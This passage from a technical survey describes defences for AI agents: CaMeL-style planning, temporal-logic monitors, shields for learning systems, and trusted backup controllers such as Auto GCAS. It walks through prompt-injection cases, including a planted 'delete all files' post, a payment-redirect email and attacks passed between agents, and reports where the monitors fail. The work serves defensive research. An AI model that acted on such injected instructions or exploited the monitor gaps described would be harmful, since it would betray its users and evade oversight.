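An agent under Progent still reads the injected text and may try to act on it. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps that text away from the model that decides what to do.

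*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in a chat channel and tell him that the meeting is at 3pm. A planning model receives only this request and writes a three-step program: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the message. A second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the channel and extracts the address. If someone has posted "delete all files" there, the planning model never receives that text, so the text can't add a step to the program.

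The post could still trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address as Bob's. CaMeL therefore tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Values computed from other values inherit their tags. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the tags against a policy. One policy allows a password change only if the new password came from the user. A similar policy on recipients would block the message to the attacker, but also one to the real Bob, because his address came from the same channel.

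Planning in advance reduces the number of tasks agents complete, even without such policies. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on AssetOpsBench, where a coordinating agent delegates professional tasks to four specialists. With CaMeL on every agent but no tag policies, the share of completed tasks fell by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, it fell by 13.4 points. One difficulty is that the planner must write code to handle results it hasn't received. The researchers had to add a description of every tool's output format before the method worked reasonably well.

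The policies also block some ordinary tasks. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, with no attacks present, it completed 49 and blocked at least 17. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and many of the other failures came from poor plans. Tasks with less predictable results also need much longer plans. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the method to agents that operate a computer, and its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo.

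In return, CaMeL stops most injections. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of the reduction came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded only 1.5% of the time on Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5, although stronger attacks might have succeeded.

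The few attacks that still succeeded used the handover between agents. One agent copied untrusted text into its instructions for another, whose planner then treated the text as a request from its user. The guarantee for each agent therefore doesn't extend to the group. When the researchers made agents pass instructions and data separately, no attack succeeded, but the task completion rate on AssetOpsBench fell by another 3.2 points.

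### Checking an action against history

Whether an agent may delete a file can depend on what happened earlier. Temporal logic gives a precise way to write such rules. "No deletion without an earlier approval of that object" becomes:

ALWAYS, for every object o: delete(o) → ONCE approved(o)

The arrow means "only if", and ONCE means "at some point up to now". A monitor can check the rule by keeping a list of approved objects and consulting it at each deletion. Here is a short invented trace:

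| Step | Event | Approved so far | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User approves deleting draft.docx | draft.docx | No deletion to check |
| 2 | Agent deletes draft.docx | draft.docx | Complies |
| 3 | Agent deletes accounts.xlsx | draft.docx | Violation |
| 4 | User approves deleting accounts.xlsx | both files | Too late |

A gate can enforce this rule by blocking step 3. However, an approval under this formula never expires, so if someone creates a new draft.docx next year, the agent may delete that one too. Changing ONCE to ONCE[0,24], with time in hours, makes the approval expire after a day.

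The program MonPoly checks logs against formulas of this kind, which can refer to particular objects and to elapsed time. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) gave it a rule that data may leave a system only with consent from the past 24 hours. On logs they wrote for the test, MonPoly accepted a transfer 12 hours after consent and flagged an identical one after 48 hours.

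If the agent writes its whole plan first, a program can also check temporal rules before anything runs. Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, does this with CaMeL's plans. It turns a plan into a diagram of all the paths the plan could take, and a model checker searches these paths for violations. In their example, a security agent must get approval before cutting a computer off from the network. If the plan omits the approval, the checker returns the path that breaks the rule, and the planner uses it to repair the plan.

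CaMeLoT can also check a liveness rule, such as "every ticket that the agent opens must eventually be resolved or escalated". No gate can enforce such a rule during a run, but the model checker has the complete plan, including its end. The check shows only that the plan contains the necessary step, which may still fail when it runs. The check also cannot cover facts that emerge only during the run, such as who currently has access to a file, so CaMeLoT could fully reproduce only 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies that the researchers tried to express in it.

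### Five rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested temporal rules on attacks that other researchers had already recorded. They wrote five general rules, each requiring an earlier approval for one type of action:

- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- moving money
- sending data out
- changing a device or a setting

A program classified each tool call by looking for words such as "delete" or "transfer" in the tool's name. The rules accepted any earlier approval in the same run, so they would have missed the violation in the table above.

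The rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks in the AgentDojo recordings of an agent running GPT-4o. They flagged 71.8% of the 483 attacks in STAC, a collection in which a series of ordinary-looking tool calls leads to a harmful one. But they also flagged 36 of AgentDojo's 123 harmless runs (29.3%). In banking tasks they flagged 79% of harmless runs, because a banking agent has to move money. The researchers conclude that the rules could select runs for human review but should not block actions.

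A warning can prevent harm only if it comes before the harmful call runs. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule flagged something before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. In 17.7%, the first flag was on the harmful call itself, which a gate could still have blocked. In the remaining 29.9%, no rule flagged anything. Some of the early flags may have been false alarms about legitimate steps that happened to precede the attack. On STAC, the first flag usually came at the harmful call, and only 11.8% of chains produced an earlier one.

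These results provide little evidence about temporal logic itself, because the recordings lacked the history that the rules refer to. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an approval, because the user sends a single message stating the task and has no chance to approve anything afterwards. The rule "no moving money without approval" therefore amounted to "no moving money", and a list of forbidden words would have produced the same flags. The recordings also lacked timestamps, so the researchers couldn't test any rule with a time limit.

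STAC includes several messages from the user, but the researchers found permission before the harmful step in only 3 of 483 chains. Permission is more common in τ-bench, a benchmark whose agents must get a customer's confirmation before changing anything. There, the user gave explicit permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many the rules would catch.

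The AgentDojo recordings contain some useful history, such as whom the user has paid before. In one kind of banking attack, an email tells the agent to pay an unfamiliar account. A legitimate run may contain the same three calls (read the inbox, look up past transactions, send money), but the money goes to a known supplier. Kekatos and colleagues replaced the rule on moving money with one that flags only payments to accounts missing from earlier records. The new rule flagged 24% of harmless banking runs, down from 44%, but it also flagged fewer successful attacks, 70% instead of 79%. The test had only 25 harmless runs, but the change also removed false alarms in recordings of most other models. An attacker can corrupt the history that such a rule relies on, but it helped to accept data only from a source the agent had queried.

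### Who writes the rules, and how gaps come to light

Experts can write rules that cover many cases at once. A single AgentSpec rule, which stops a robot from pouring liquid onto things that shouldn't get wet, prevented 96 hazardous scenarios. But hand-written rules can miss cases that the experts didn't foresee. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this criticism of Progent, whose guarantees depend on correct and complete policies.

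Language models can draft rules too. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 about a tenth of their coding and household scenarios as examples and tested its rules on the rest. The rules caught 87% of the risky code. For the household robot, nearly everything the rules stopped was unsafe, but they missed 29% of the unsafe cases. For driving, o1 had no examples of violations to learn from, and its rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios.

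Some of o1's rules were too narrow. Given examples about deleting particular configuration files, it wrote a rule that protected those files but not similar ones. Other rules were too broad. Given a vague instruction about spills, it banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. Tests on new cases exposed both kinds of mistake only because they included safe tasks as well as hazardous ones.

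Nikolaou and colleagues let the model propose a requirement only by filling in one of ten fixed forms, such as "tool B may run only after tool A". Ordinary code then rejects any proposal that names a nonexistent tool and translates the rest into temporal logic. This prevents malformed rules, though the model can still misread what the user wanted. To test the checker, the researchers made seven copies of a safe plan and broke a different rule in each, and the checker caught all seven violations.

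A correct rule can also fail because the code that supplies its inputs is wrong. Kekatos and colleagues originally counted any tool with "ack" (for "acknowledge") in its name as an approval. This included the tool for adding a user to Slack, a chat service, so the rules ignored every risky action that came after a user was added. After the researchers fixed this and a similar error, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful AgentDojo attacks, up from 61.6%.

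A better logic engine would not have found this mistake. The researchers ran the STAC rules through MonPoly, a version of MonPoly whose algorithm has been mathematically proved correct, and a separately developed monitor. All three flagged the same 347 chains, which is good evidence that they applied the formula correctly, but they all relied on the same translation of tool names into events. To check that translation, the researchers labelled 54 tools by hand and found that the program had classified 47 correctly.

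Recorded attacks can also show where rules are missing. In 136 of the 483 STAC chains, the harmful step matched none of the five types of action, often because it edited a spam filter, changed a calendar or added text to a file. More rules could cover some of these steps. But in about 29% of STAC chains, the harm was in the content of the text or in how the agent handled a tool's results. Rules about types of action could catch these chains only by flagging the step that delivered the harm.

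## How does a shield keep a learning system safe?

An action can obey every rule when it happens and still make a later violation unavoidable. A car speeding towards a cliff has not yet broken a rule against driving off it, but once the car is too close to stop, no gate can keep it from going over. A shield is a gate that blocks actions early enough to leave a safe way to continue, so it needs a model of how the environment responds to actions.

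Most shields for AI protect systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The system has to try actions to find out what they do, so it can cause harm during training as well as afterwards.

### Building a shield

In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues wanted to protect hardware too complicated to prove correct. One of their examples is a traffic-light controller for a crossing between a highway and a farm road. The controller may use sensors, timers and the weather to keep traffic moving, but only three rules are critical. The two roads must never both have a green light, both must have a red light when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before green switches from one road to the other.

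The shield reads the controller's output and corrects it in the same step. It can't halt the system the way Schneider's monitors do, or hold an output back the way edit automata do, because the lights must always show something.

Bloem and colleagues also require minimum interference, a version of transparency in which the shield corrects an output only when necessary and changes it as little as possible.

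Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted the method to learning systems. The construction has five steps:

1. Write the rules, which must be safety properties, in temporal logic. Translate them into an automaton, a simple machine that keeps track of what the rules currently require.
2. Write an abstract model of the environment. It lists what might happen after each action, without probabilities, and can leave out anything irrelevant to the rules. It must include everything relevant that the real environment might do.
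3. Combine the two into a game. The system chooses actions, and the environment, treated as an opponent, chooses any response that the model permits. The system loses if it ever breaks a rule.
4. Remove every state in which a rule is already broken. Then remove every state in which each available action could lead to a removed state, and repeat until nothing more drops out.
5. In each remaining state, allow every action that leads to another remaining state whatever the environment does.

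Every remaining state has at least one allowed action, because step 4 removed the states that had none. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action could lead to a violation that nothing could then prevent.

### A tank with a slow valve

Suppose the level in a tank must stay between 1 and 9. In each step, an open valve raises the level by 1 or 2, and a closed valve lowers it by 1 or 2. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least two steps before it switches. The learning system controls the valve, and the environment determines whether the level moves by 1 or 2.

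A state in this game consists of the level, the valve's setting, and whether the valve is free to change, which makes 36 states within the permitted levels. Four of them are losing. If the valve opened one step ago and the level is already 8 or 9, the valve has to stay open and the tank may overflow. If it closed one step ago and the level is 1 or 2, the tank may run too low. Another pass finds no more losing states.

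Suppose the valve is closed and free to change, and the level is 6. Opening it takes the level to 7 or 8, which can't cause an overflow on the next step, but the valve must then stay open for a second step, which could take the level from 8 to 10. The shield therefore forbids opening at level 6. It allows opening at level 5, because the level can reach at most 7 after the first step and 9 after the second.

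The same reasoning gives the complete shield for a valve that is free to change:

| Level | Valve is closed | Valve is open |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Must open | Must stay open |
| 3–4 | Either | Must stay open |
| 5 | Either | Either |
| 6–7 | Must stay closed | Either |
| 8–9 | Must stay closed | Must close |

If the valve had to keep each setting for three steps, the procedure would need another pass. A valve that had just opened at level 6 or 7 would then also be in a losing state, because the level could reach 8 or 9 while the valve still had to stay open for one more step.

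The tank in Alshiekh and colleagues' paper holds 100 litres, and its valve must keep each setting for three seconds. The game used to compute the shield has 602 states, and the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres.

### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A shield can act before or after the learning system chooses an action. A shield that acts before gives the system a list of safe actions to pick from. A shield that acts after replaces the system's choice only if it is unsafe. For example, with the tank at level 6 and the valve closed, the first kind of shield would offer only "stay closed". If the system chose "open", the second kind would keep the valve closed.

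Correction also works on a system that has finished training and has no information about the shield. During training, the designer has to decide whether to penalize the system for a corrected action or give it the reward that the replacement earned. If the system gets the replacement's reward, it may keep proposing unsafe actions, since the shield makes them harmless. Penalties don't guarantee that it will stop either, so the shield has to stay on after training.

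Alshiekh and colleagues tested both arrangements in small simulations. A car learning to drive around a block never crashed with a shield, but was still crashing without one at the end of the experiment. In Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented every violation of its two rules without changing the score. In the tank and in two grid worlds, shielded systems usually learned faster. The shields for the car, the tank and the grid worlds each took two seconds or less to build.

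### Allowing a small risk

The shields described so far block any action that could lead to an unavoidable violation, however unlikely. If a robot's wheels sometimes slip, such a shield may block nearly every useful action. Probabilistic shields aim instead to keep the chance of failure below a limit. They need a Markov decision process (MDP), a model that gives the probability of each outcome of an action.

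Earlier probabilistic shields compared each action with the safest alternative available at the time. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that this comparison does not limit the total risk. In their example, restated here with a robot, the robot passes three points. At each of the first two, it can take a shortcut that has a 10% chance of a crash. At the last, a 10% chance of a crash is unavoidable.

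Either shortcut alone raises the robot's risk from 10% to 19%. A shield that blocks only actions that more than double the risk would therefore allow both, bringing the total risk to 27.1% (1 − 0.9³). If the limit is 20%, the robot may take one shortcut but not two, so the shield has to account for what it has already allowed.

Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can always both keep every agent within the limit and leave alone every agent that would have stayed within it anyway. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into a left or a right room, and the limit on crashes is 50%. Each room has a safe exit and an exit that always causes a crash. An agent that would take the bad exit in only one room, whether left or right, crashes half the time, which is within the limit. An agent that would take it in both rooms always crashes.

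When the robot heads for the bad exit in the left room, the shield can't tell from that run what the agent would have done in the right room. To leave both acceptable agents alone, the shield must allow the bad exit in both rooms, but then the third agent crashes every time. This conflict disappears when the limit is zero, so the original shields could guarantee safety without interfering with acceptable agents.

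An operator can still decide in advance where to allow the risk, for example by permitting the bad exit only in the left room. Heck and colleagues automate this choice. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through a log of an agent's proposed actions. They permit each one only if the worst agent that the new shield would allow still stays within the limit. The order matters because early permissions use up risk that might have been better used for later ones.

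The shield can also add permissions while the agent is in use, but only between runs. If it added them during a run, it could allow the bad exit in whichever room the robot entered, and the third agent would again crash every time.

These results are for agents that pursued reward without regard to safety, with a 20% limit on the chance of failure:

| Shield | Drone delivery: chance of failure | Drone delivery: actions allowed | Power management: chance of failure | Power management: actions allowed |
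|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 100% | 47.9% | 100% |
| Classical, no avoidable risk | 0% | 16.0% | 0% | 77.1% |
| Earlier probabilistic type | 13.9% | 91.5% | 47.9% | About 100% |
| New type, updated between runs | 19.7% | 73.3% | 6.2% | 87.0% |

The earlier type did well on the drone task, where it allowed more actions than the new shield and still stayed within the limit. On power management it had no effect on the risk, including when the limit was 5% or 1%. An operator would have to test it on each task to find out which result to expect. The new shield provably stays within the limit if the probabilities in its model are right.

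### Shielding without a known model

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) addresses the case in which nobody knows those probabilities beforehand. It trains two controllers at once, a task controller that learns to earn reward and a backup that learns only to avoid violations. Before each action, it estimates the chance of a violation if the proposed action goes ahead and the backup acts for the rest of the run. If that chance is below the allowance for the step, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup chooses an action.

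The step allowances add up to no more than the run's limit. Goodall and Belardinelli state a theorem that the total risk then stays within that limit, whatever actions the task controller proposes, as long as the backup alone would have stayed within it.

The proof appears to leave out the risk from the backup's actions before the task controller acts. Suppose the limit is 4%, split equally between two steps, and the first step carries an unavoidable risk of 3.6%. That exceeds the step's 2% allowance, so the backup acts. On the second step, RECREG can still allow an action with a risk of 1.9%, which brings the total risk to about 5.4%. The theorem holds if the backup has no risk at the start. More generally, the total risk can't exceed the backup's initial risk plus the sum of the allowances.

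The guarantee also depends on estimating each action's risk correctly, and RECREG's three modes differ in how they do this:

| Mode | How it gets the risk of an action | When the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Calculates it from the true probabilities, which someone must supply | From the start of training |
| Model-based | Estimates the probabilities from experience, then calculates the risk | With high probability, once the system has tried every action in every state often enough |
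| Model-free | Learns the risk directly from experience | Only in the limit, if the system keeps trying every action in every state forever |

For the model-based mode, "often enough" can mean an enormous number of tries. The number grows with the number of states and with (H/ε′)², where H is how many steps ahead the system checks and ε′ is the error it can tolerate in the risk. In Mini Pacman, one of the test games, there are 8,124 states and the system checks 20 steps ahead. The risk limit is 1% over 100 steps, so ε′ must be below 0.01%. These terms alone give more than 300 trillion tries of each action in each state. A sharper proof might need far fewer, but for now the theorem is of little use for a training run of realistic length. To collect this experience, the system would also have to try dangerous actions before the guarantee applies.

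Mini Pacman was the hardest of the small test environments. The player must collect food without ever meeting a ghost, and the target was to avoid the ghost in 99% of games:

| Method | Games without a violation | Average reward (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 39.6% | 0.989 |
| RECREG, exact | 99.7% | 0.995 |
| RECREG, model-based | 98.4% | 0.063 |
| RECREG, model-free | 89.4% | 0.912 |

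The system was safe and successful when it had the true probabilities. Without them, the model-based mode came close to the safety target but rarely collected the food, while the model-free mode usually collected the food but fell far short of the safety target.

Results were better in five simpler environments, where these two modes met the target in nine of ten cases. For three versions of a larger grid world, the paper gives the target as 99% in one place and 97.5% in another. Five of the six results miss the higher target, and one misses the lower. All of these figures come from the last 100 runs of training, so they leave out violations from earlier in training, when the system had learned less.

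Goodall and Belardinelli also built a version for environments too large for these methods. It learns to predict from images what will happen, then simulates the proposed action followed by the backup. In Seaquest, it cut violations of a rule about returning to the surface within 30 steps by 86% compared with an unshielded system. It cut violations of a broader rule, which included not being hit by enemies, by only 16%. It earned more reward than the unshielded system in both cases. In a simulated driving task, it cut violations by 91%, but reward also fell by 22%. The reductions in violations are useful, but a guarantee would require the learned predictions to be accurate enough, and nobody has shown that they are.

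### What the guarantee depends on

Even a shield with a complete proof can fail if the model is wrong. If the environment does something the model excludes, the construction counts the game as won and places no further requirements on the shield. Suppose a pressure surge can raise the tank by 3 levels in one step. Opening at level 5, which the shield allows, could then raise the tank to level 8, and the compulsory second step could raise it to 10 or more.

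An engineer can add surges to the model, but the shield will then allow fewer actions. If the model includes every conceivable fault, there may be no safe actions left. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach. They argue that it is unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment, because the shield has no other way to identify safe actions.

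The specification can be wrong too. One of RECREG's test rules requires an agent that enters a square marked B to stay there for one more step. The formula printed in the appendix requires only that an agent that enters such a square on the next step is on one at that step, which is always true. This may well be a misprint that never reached the code, but a shield built from the printed formula would never block anything. The proof that the shield enforces its specification would still be valid.

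The shield also depends on accurate information about the current state. If the tank's sensor reads 5 when the level is 6, the shield will allow the valve to open and the tank may overflow. An engineer who knows that readings can be off by one can prevent this by having the shield allow opening only at readings of 4 or below. The Seaquest experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues avoided this problem because the shield took the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator, while the learning system received only images of the screen. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the shield's logic, but it doesn't show how well a shield would work on a real submarine, where it would have to rely on sensors.

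A shield's corrections can also fail. Many shields work with true-or-false statements, such as "the speed is above 20", while the machine needs a number. A shield might then call for a speed that is both above 20 and below 10. *Shield Synthesis for Real* (2019) avoids this by checking, while building the shield, that each correction can be satisfied by some real value.

### Large environments and hidden states

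The tank has only 36 states, but ten such tanks fed by one pump would have 36¹⁰, or about 3.7 quadrillion. Complicated rules add to the problem because, in Bloem and colleagues' method, each extra state needed to track them at least quadruples the worst-case time to build a shield.

The main reply is that a shield needs to model only what matters for safety. The simulated car's steering depended on its position and heading, but its shield tracked only which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. This works well when a few measurements determine what is safe. Building such a model is much harder for an agent like the email assistant, because nobody can list everything a stranger might write to it or what would follow from each reply.

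A shield can also check actions as they come up instead of preparing for every state in advance. Heck and colleagues describe online shields that look a fixed number of steps ahead, which saves work but means they miss any danger beyond that horizon. A shield that looked only one step ahead would allow the tank's valve to open at level 6. RECREG's proofs assume that some finite horizon is long enough, and its designers suggest finding it from knowledge of the environment or by increasing it until the system is safe enough. Checking during a run also takes time. On Mini Pacman, the model-free mode ran at about 2,600 steps per second, compared with about 250 for the model-based mode and 27 when that mode estimated risks by random sampling.

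Often the shield can't observe the whole state. If the tank's sensor reports only "low", "medium" or "high", and "medium" covers levels 4 to 6, the shield must forbid opening at "medium" because the level might be 6. In general, it can allow only actions that are safe in every state consistent with its observations so far. Goodall and Belardinelli cite earlier work showing that guarantees are still possible in this setting if the designer knows which states can follow which. Their own image-based version doesn't need that knowledge because it learns a summary of past observations, but its guarantee holds only if the learned model is accurate.

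## How does a trusted backup controller take over?

A shield works out every action that leaves some safe way to continue, whereas a backup controller needs only one safe way, which an engineer designs in advance. The monitor then only has to check whether the backup could still recover from the current state.

### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described this arrangement in 2001 in a paper called "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), who wrote her dissertation under Sha, explains that his Simplex architecture combines two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. It has four parts:

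- a high-performance controller, which may be too complicated to verify
- a backup controller, which performs less well but is simple enough to verify
- a monitor, which checks whether the system is still safe
- a switch, which gives control to one controller or the other

Sorting a list is a simple example. Suppose nobody has verified a fast sorting program. A short check can establish whether its output is in order and contains the same items as the input. If the output fails the check or doesn't arrive in time, a slow but proven program sorts the original list, so the final result is correct no matter what the fast program does.

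Another way to guard against faulty software is to have several teams write different versions of it. In slides on *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo summarises Sha's finding that splitting a budget this way can raise or lower reliability, depending on how the versions are combined. A simple, reliable core that keeps the critical functions running matters more than having many versions.

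### When to switch

An aircraft can't go back to an earlier position the way the sorting program can start again from the original list, so the switch has to act while the backup can still recover.

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 feet per second, and the backup needs 400 feet to stop the descent. The monitor checks once a second whether the aircraft is below a threshold height, and switching to the backup takes another half second. The aircraft can therefore fall for up to 1.5 seconds, or 150 feet, after crossing the threshold and before the backup takes control, so the threshold must be at least 550 feet. With a threshold of 500 feet, the backup might take over at 350 feet, which is too low to stop the descent in time.

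The threshold also has to rise with the speed of descent. With an equally strong pull, the distance needed to stop a descent grows with the square of its speed. At 200 feet per second, the backup needs 1,600 feet and the delay adds 300, so the threshold rises to 1,900 feet.

An engineer could add a 200-foot margin for errors, which would raise the slower aircraft's threshold to 750 feet. But the backup would then interrupt a pilot who planned to pull up at 600 feet and would have levelled off safely at 200.

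### A pattern for aircraft

ASTM International, a standards body, has standardized this arrangement for aircraft. Its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) covers functions not developed to traditional aerospace standards, such as off-the-shelf software. Engineers normally have to establish that software is safe before it flies. Under F3269, trusted components can instead monitor the function during flight and take over from it.

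*Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy Architecture* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) describes a pattern in which a "complex function", which can be an autopilot or a human pilot, normally flies the aircraft. If a safety monitor detects imminent danger, a switch hands control to a recovery function whose only purpose is to return the aircraft to a safe state.

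The developer has to justify relying on the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, but doesn't have to prove that the complex function is safe. ASTM requires these trusted components to meet the design assurance level (a grade of engineering rigour) that a safety assessment assigns them. The data they use matter just as much, because a correct monitor with a wrong map can still let an aircraft hit a mountain.

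### Avoiding the ground

The US Air Force has used a backup of this kind on F-16 fighters since 2014. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The pilot may be disoriented, concentrating on a target, or unconscious after a hard turn. Warnings can't help an unconscious pilot, and Hook and colleagues cite research in which pilots ignored or disabled warning systems because of frequent false alarms.

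The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, works in five steps:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now.
2. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain, plus a buffer for clearance.
3. If the path stays clear of the buffer, it does nothing, even if the aircraft is diving, because a recovery is still possible.
4. When the path touches the buffer, it takes control. An F-16 rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity.
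5. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, it returns control to the pilot.

The pilot can override the system at any time. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a student who lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system rolled the aircraft level and began to pull up. The student then regained consciousness and pulled harder.

Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014, but gives no date for this count. The latest dated total, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, is 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the most recent confirmed save in July 2020. The system has been on F-35 fighters since 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reported in September 2026 that the Navy would install it on two more types of aircraft.

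These saves are strong evidence that the system can work in real emergencies. But a count of saves leaves out failed recoveries and unnecessary interventions, so neither error rate can be calculated from it. Some backups also act too rarely for their record in use to show much about their reliability. More than 2,500 civil aircraft carry Garmin Autoland, which can land an aircraft in an emergency. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation outside tests, which was successful.

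### Three ways out for a small aircraft

NASA adapted the fighter system for small aircraft and drones. A small aircraft can't pull up at 5g, and certified autopilots generally stay below 2g (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024, *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification Roadmap*). To compensate, NASA's version evaluates three recoveries: a climbing turn to the left, a straight climb, and a climbing turn to the right.

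The system takes over only when the last of its three escape paths touches the buffer. Suppose an aircraft is flying towards a ridge. The straight climb becomes impossible first, then the left turn. The system still does nothing, because the right turn would clear the terrain. When that path also touches the buffer, the system takes over and turns right. Having several escape paths lets the system leave the pilot in control for longer.

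Existing rules could prevent such a backup from acting when it is most needed. The manual for one Piper Cherokee autopilot requires pilots to disengage it below 800 feet, or below 200 feet on approach. A system that used this autopilot would need an exception for emergencies.

LeClair and colleagues also recommend that the system switch to standby if its position, altitude or speed data become too inaccurate. It would then fail open, leaving the pilot in control but without protection.

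### Testing protection

Hook and colleagues evaluated NASA's version in a study sponsored by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation. They simulated 64,493 flights of a Cessna 172, a common small aircraft, over flat and mountainous terrain in southern California to measure how often the system prevented a crash.

Each simulation began with a random position, speed, bank angle, course, rate of climb or descent, and wind. The researchers rejected any starting point at which the system would already have intervened. One autopilot then deliberately flew the aircraft towards the ground. If the system triggered a recovery, a second autopilot took over and carried it out. The researchers compared the flight path with a more detailed terrain map than the one the system used, and counted a crash if the path touched the ground.

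The system intervened in 49,804 simulations, and the aircraft still crashed in 771 of them, giving a protection rate of 98.45%. In one other simulation, the aircraft crashed without an intervention, but the researchers discarded that result because the aircraft had started very close to the terrain. The remaining simulations ended without an intervention or a crash.

| Recovery | Times used | Protection rate |
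|---|---|---|
| Climbing turn to the left | 7,337 | 96.61% |
| Straight climb | 598 | 97.65% |
| Climbing turn to the right | 41,869 | 98.78% |

Many of the failures happened in the mountains near stall speed, below which the wings don't produce enough lift. At that speed, the aircraft may not have enough power to climb away, however good the monitor is. The weaker result for left turns probably has a different cause. In a separate test, the predicted path differed from the simulated one mainly in left turns, by up to 200 feet in a strong wind.

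The 98.45% figure applies only to this mix of invented situations, and real emergencies could be easier or harder. The researchers also tuned the system's predictions to match the simulated Cessna, so a real Cessna might follow them less closely. All the simulations used a lightly loaded aircraft with one person aboard, but the separate test found the predictions less accurate for heavier loads.

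### Testing for nuisance

To find out how often the system would intervene unnecessarily, Hook and colleagues ran it on data from real flights and recorded when it would have taken control. Most aircraft regularly broadcast their position and speed. The researchers collected these broadcasts from Cessna 172s for January to April 2021, which gave them 8,241 stretches of flight totalling about 3,377 hours. The broadcasts arrive at most once a second and omit details such as bank angle, so the researchers estimated the missing values, ignoring the wind.

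The system would have intervened at least once in 34% of the flights, taking control 6,757 times in total, or about twice per flight hour. Nearly all of these interventions would have been unnecessary, because the aircraft had not crashed.

Most of these activations happened near airports, where a normal landing involves flying low towards the ground. To allow for this, NASA's system suppresses activations inside a rectangle around each known runway. In the March data, this raised the share of flights without an activation from 40% to 66%. But aircraft often triggered the system just outside the rectangle as they lined up to land, and pilots practising repeated landings could trigger it on every circuit. Satellite positioning errors also triggered the system by sometimes making an aircraft on the runway appear to be beside it.

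A few activations had other explanations. One pilot was practising emergency landings away from any runway, and the researchers judged several of the resulting activations to be warranted. In less than 1% of cases, data errors made the recorded altitude drop suddenly to almost zero.

Hook and colleagues suggest suppressing activations within a set distance of a runway instead of inside a rectangle. This would probably remove many of the unnecessary activations, but the system would no longer prevent crashes inside the larger zone.

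The recordings contain no crashes, so simulations were needed to test whether the system prevents them. But the simulations sent aircraft towards the ground on purpose, so they provide little evidence about ordinary flights. Most simulated recoveries did clear the ground by more than the 50-foot buffer, which suggests that the system could often have waited longer before taking over, and that doing so might make it less of a nuisance.

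LeClair and colleagues' project also flew a version of NASA's system on a real aircraft for 61.3 hours and reported few unnecessary activations. The two reports give different version numbers, so they may not cover the same software. The flight test was also far too short to check the team's goal of at most one unnecessary activation per 1,000 hours of cruising flight.

### How often may it fail?

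LeClair and colleagues have proposed to the FAA a way to certify Auto GCAS for small aircraft, but it is not FAA policy. They begin with three principles: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions.

A risk ratio measures the system's overall benefit by dividing the risk of collision with the system by the risk without it. Suppose a fleet would have 100 collisions without the system. With it, 10 still happen that the system cannot prevent, 2 happen because a recovery fails, and the system itself causes 1. The ratio is 13/100, or 0.13. Any ratio below 1 means the system reduces collisions.

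But a good ratio isn't enough, because it can hide collisions that the system causes. LeClair and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a case in which a safety system led to accidents. They therefore propose a separate limit for each type of failure, adapted from rules for systems that prevent collisions between aircraft:

| Failure | Severity | Proposed limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary but harmless activation while cruising | Minor | 1 in 1,000 |
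| Failure to avoid the terrain | Catastrophic | 1 in 1,000 |
| Wrong activation that creates a collision risk near an airport | Hazardous | 1 in 10,000 |
| Wrong activation that creates a collision risk while cruising | Hazardous | 1 in 100,000 |

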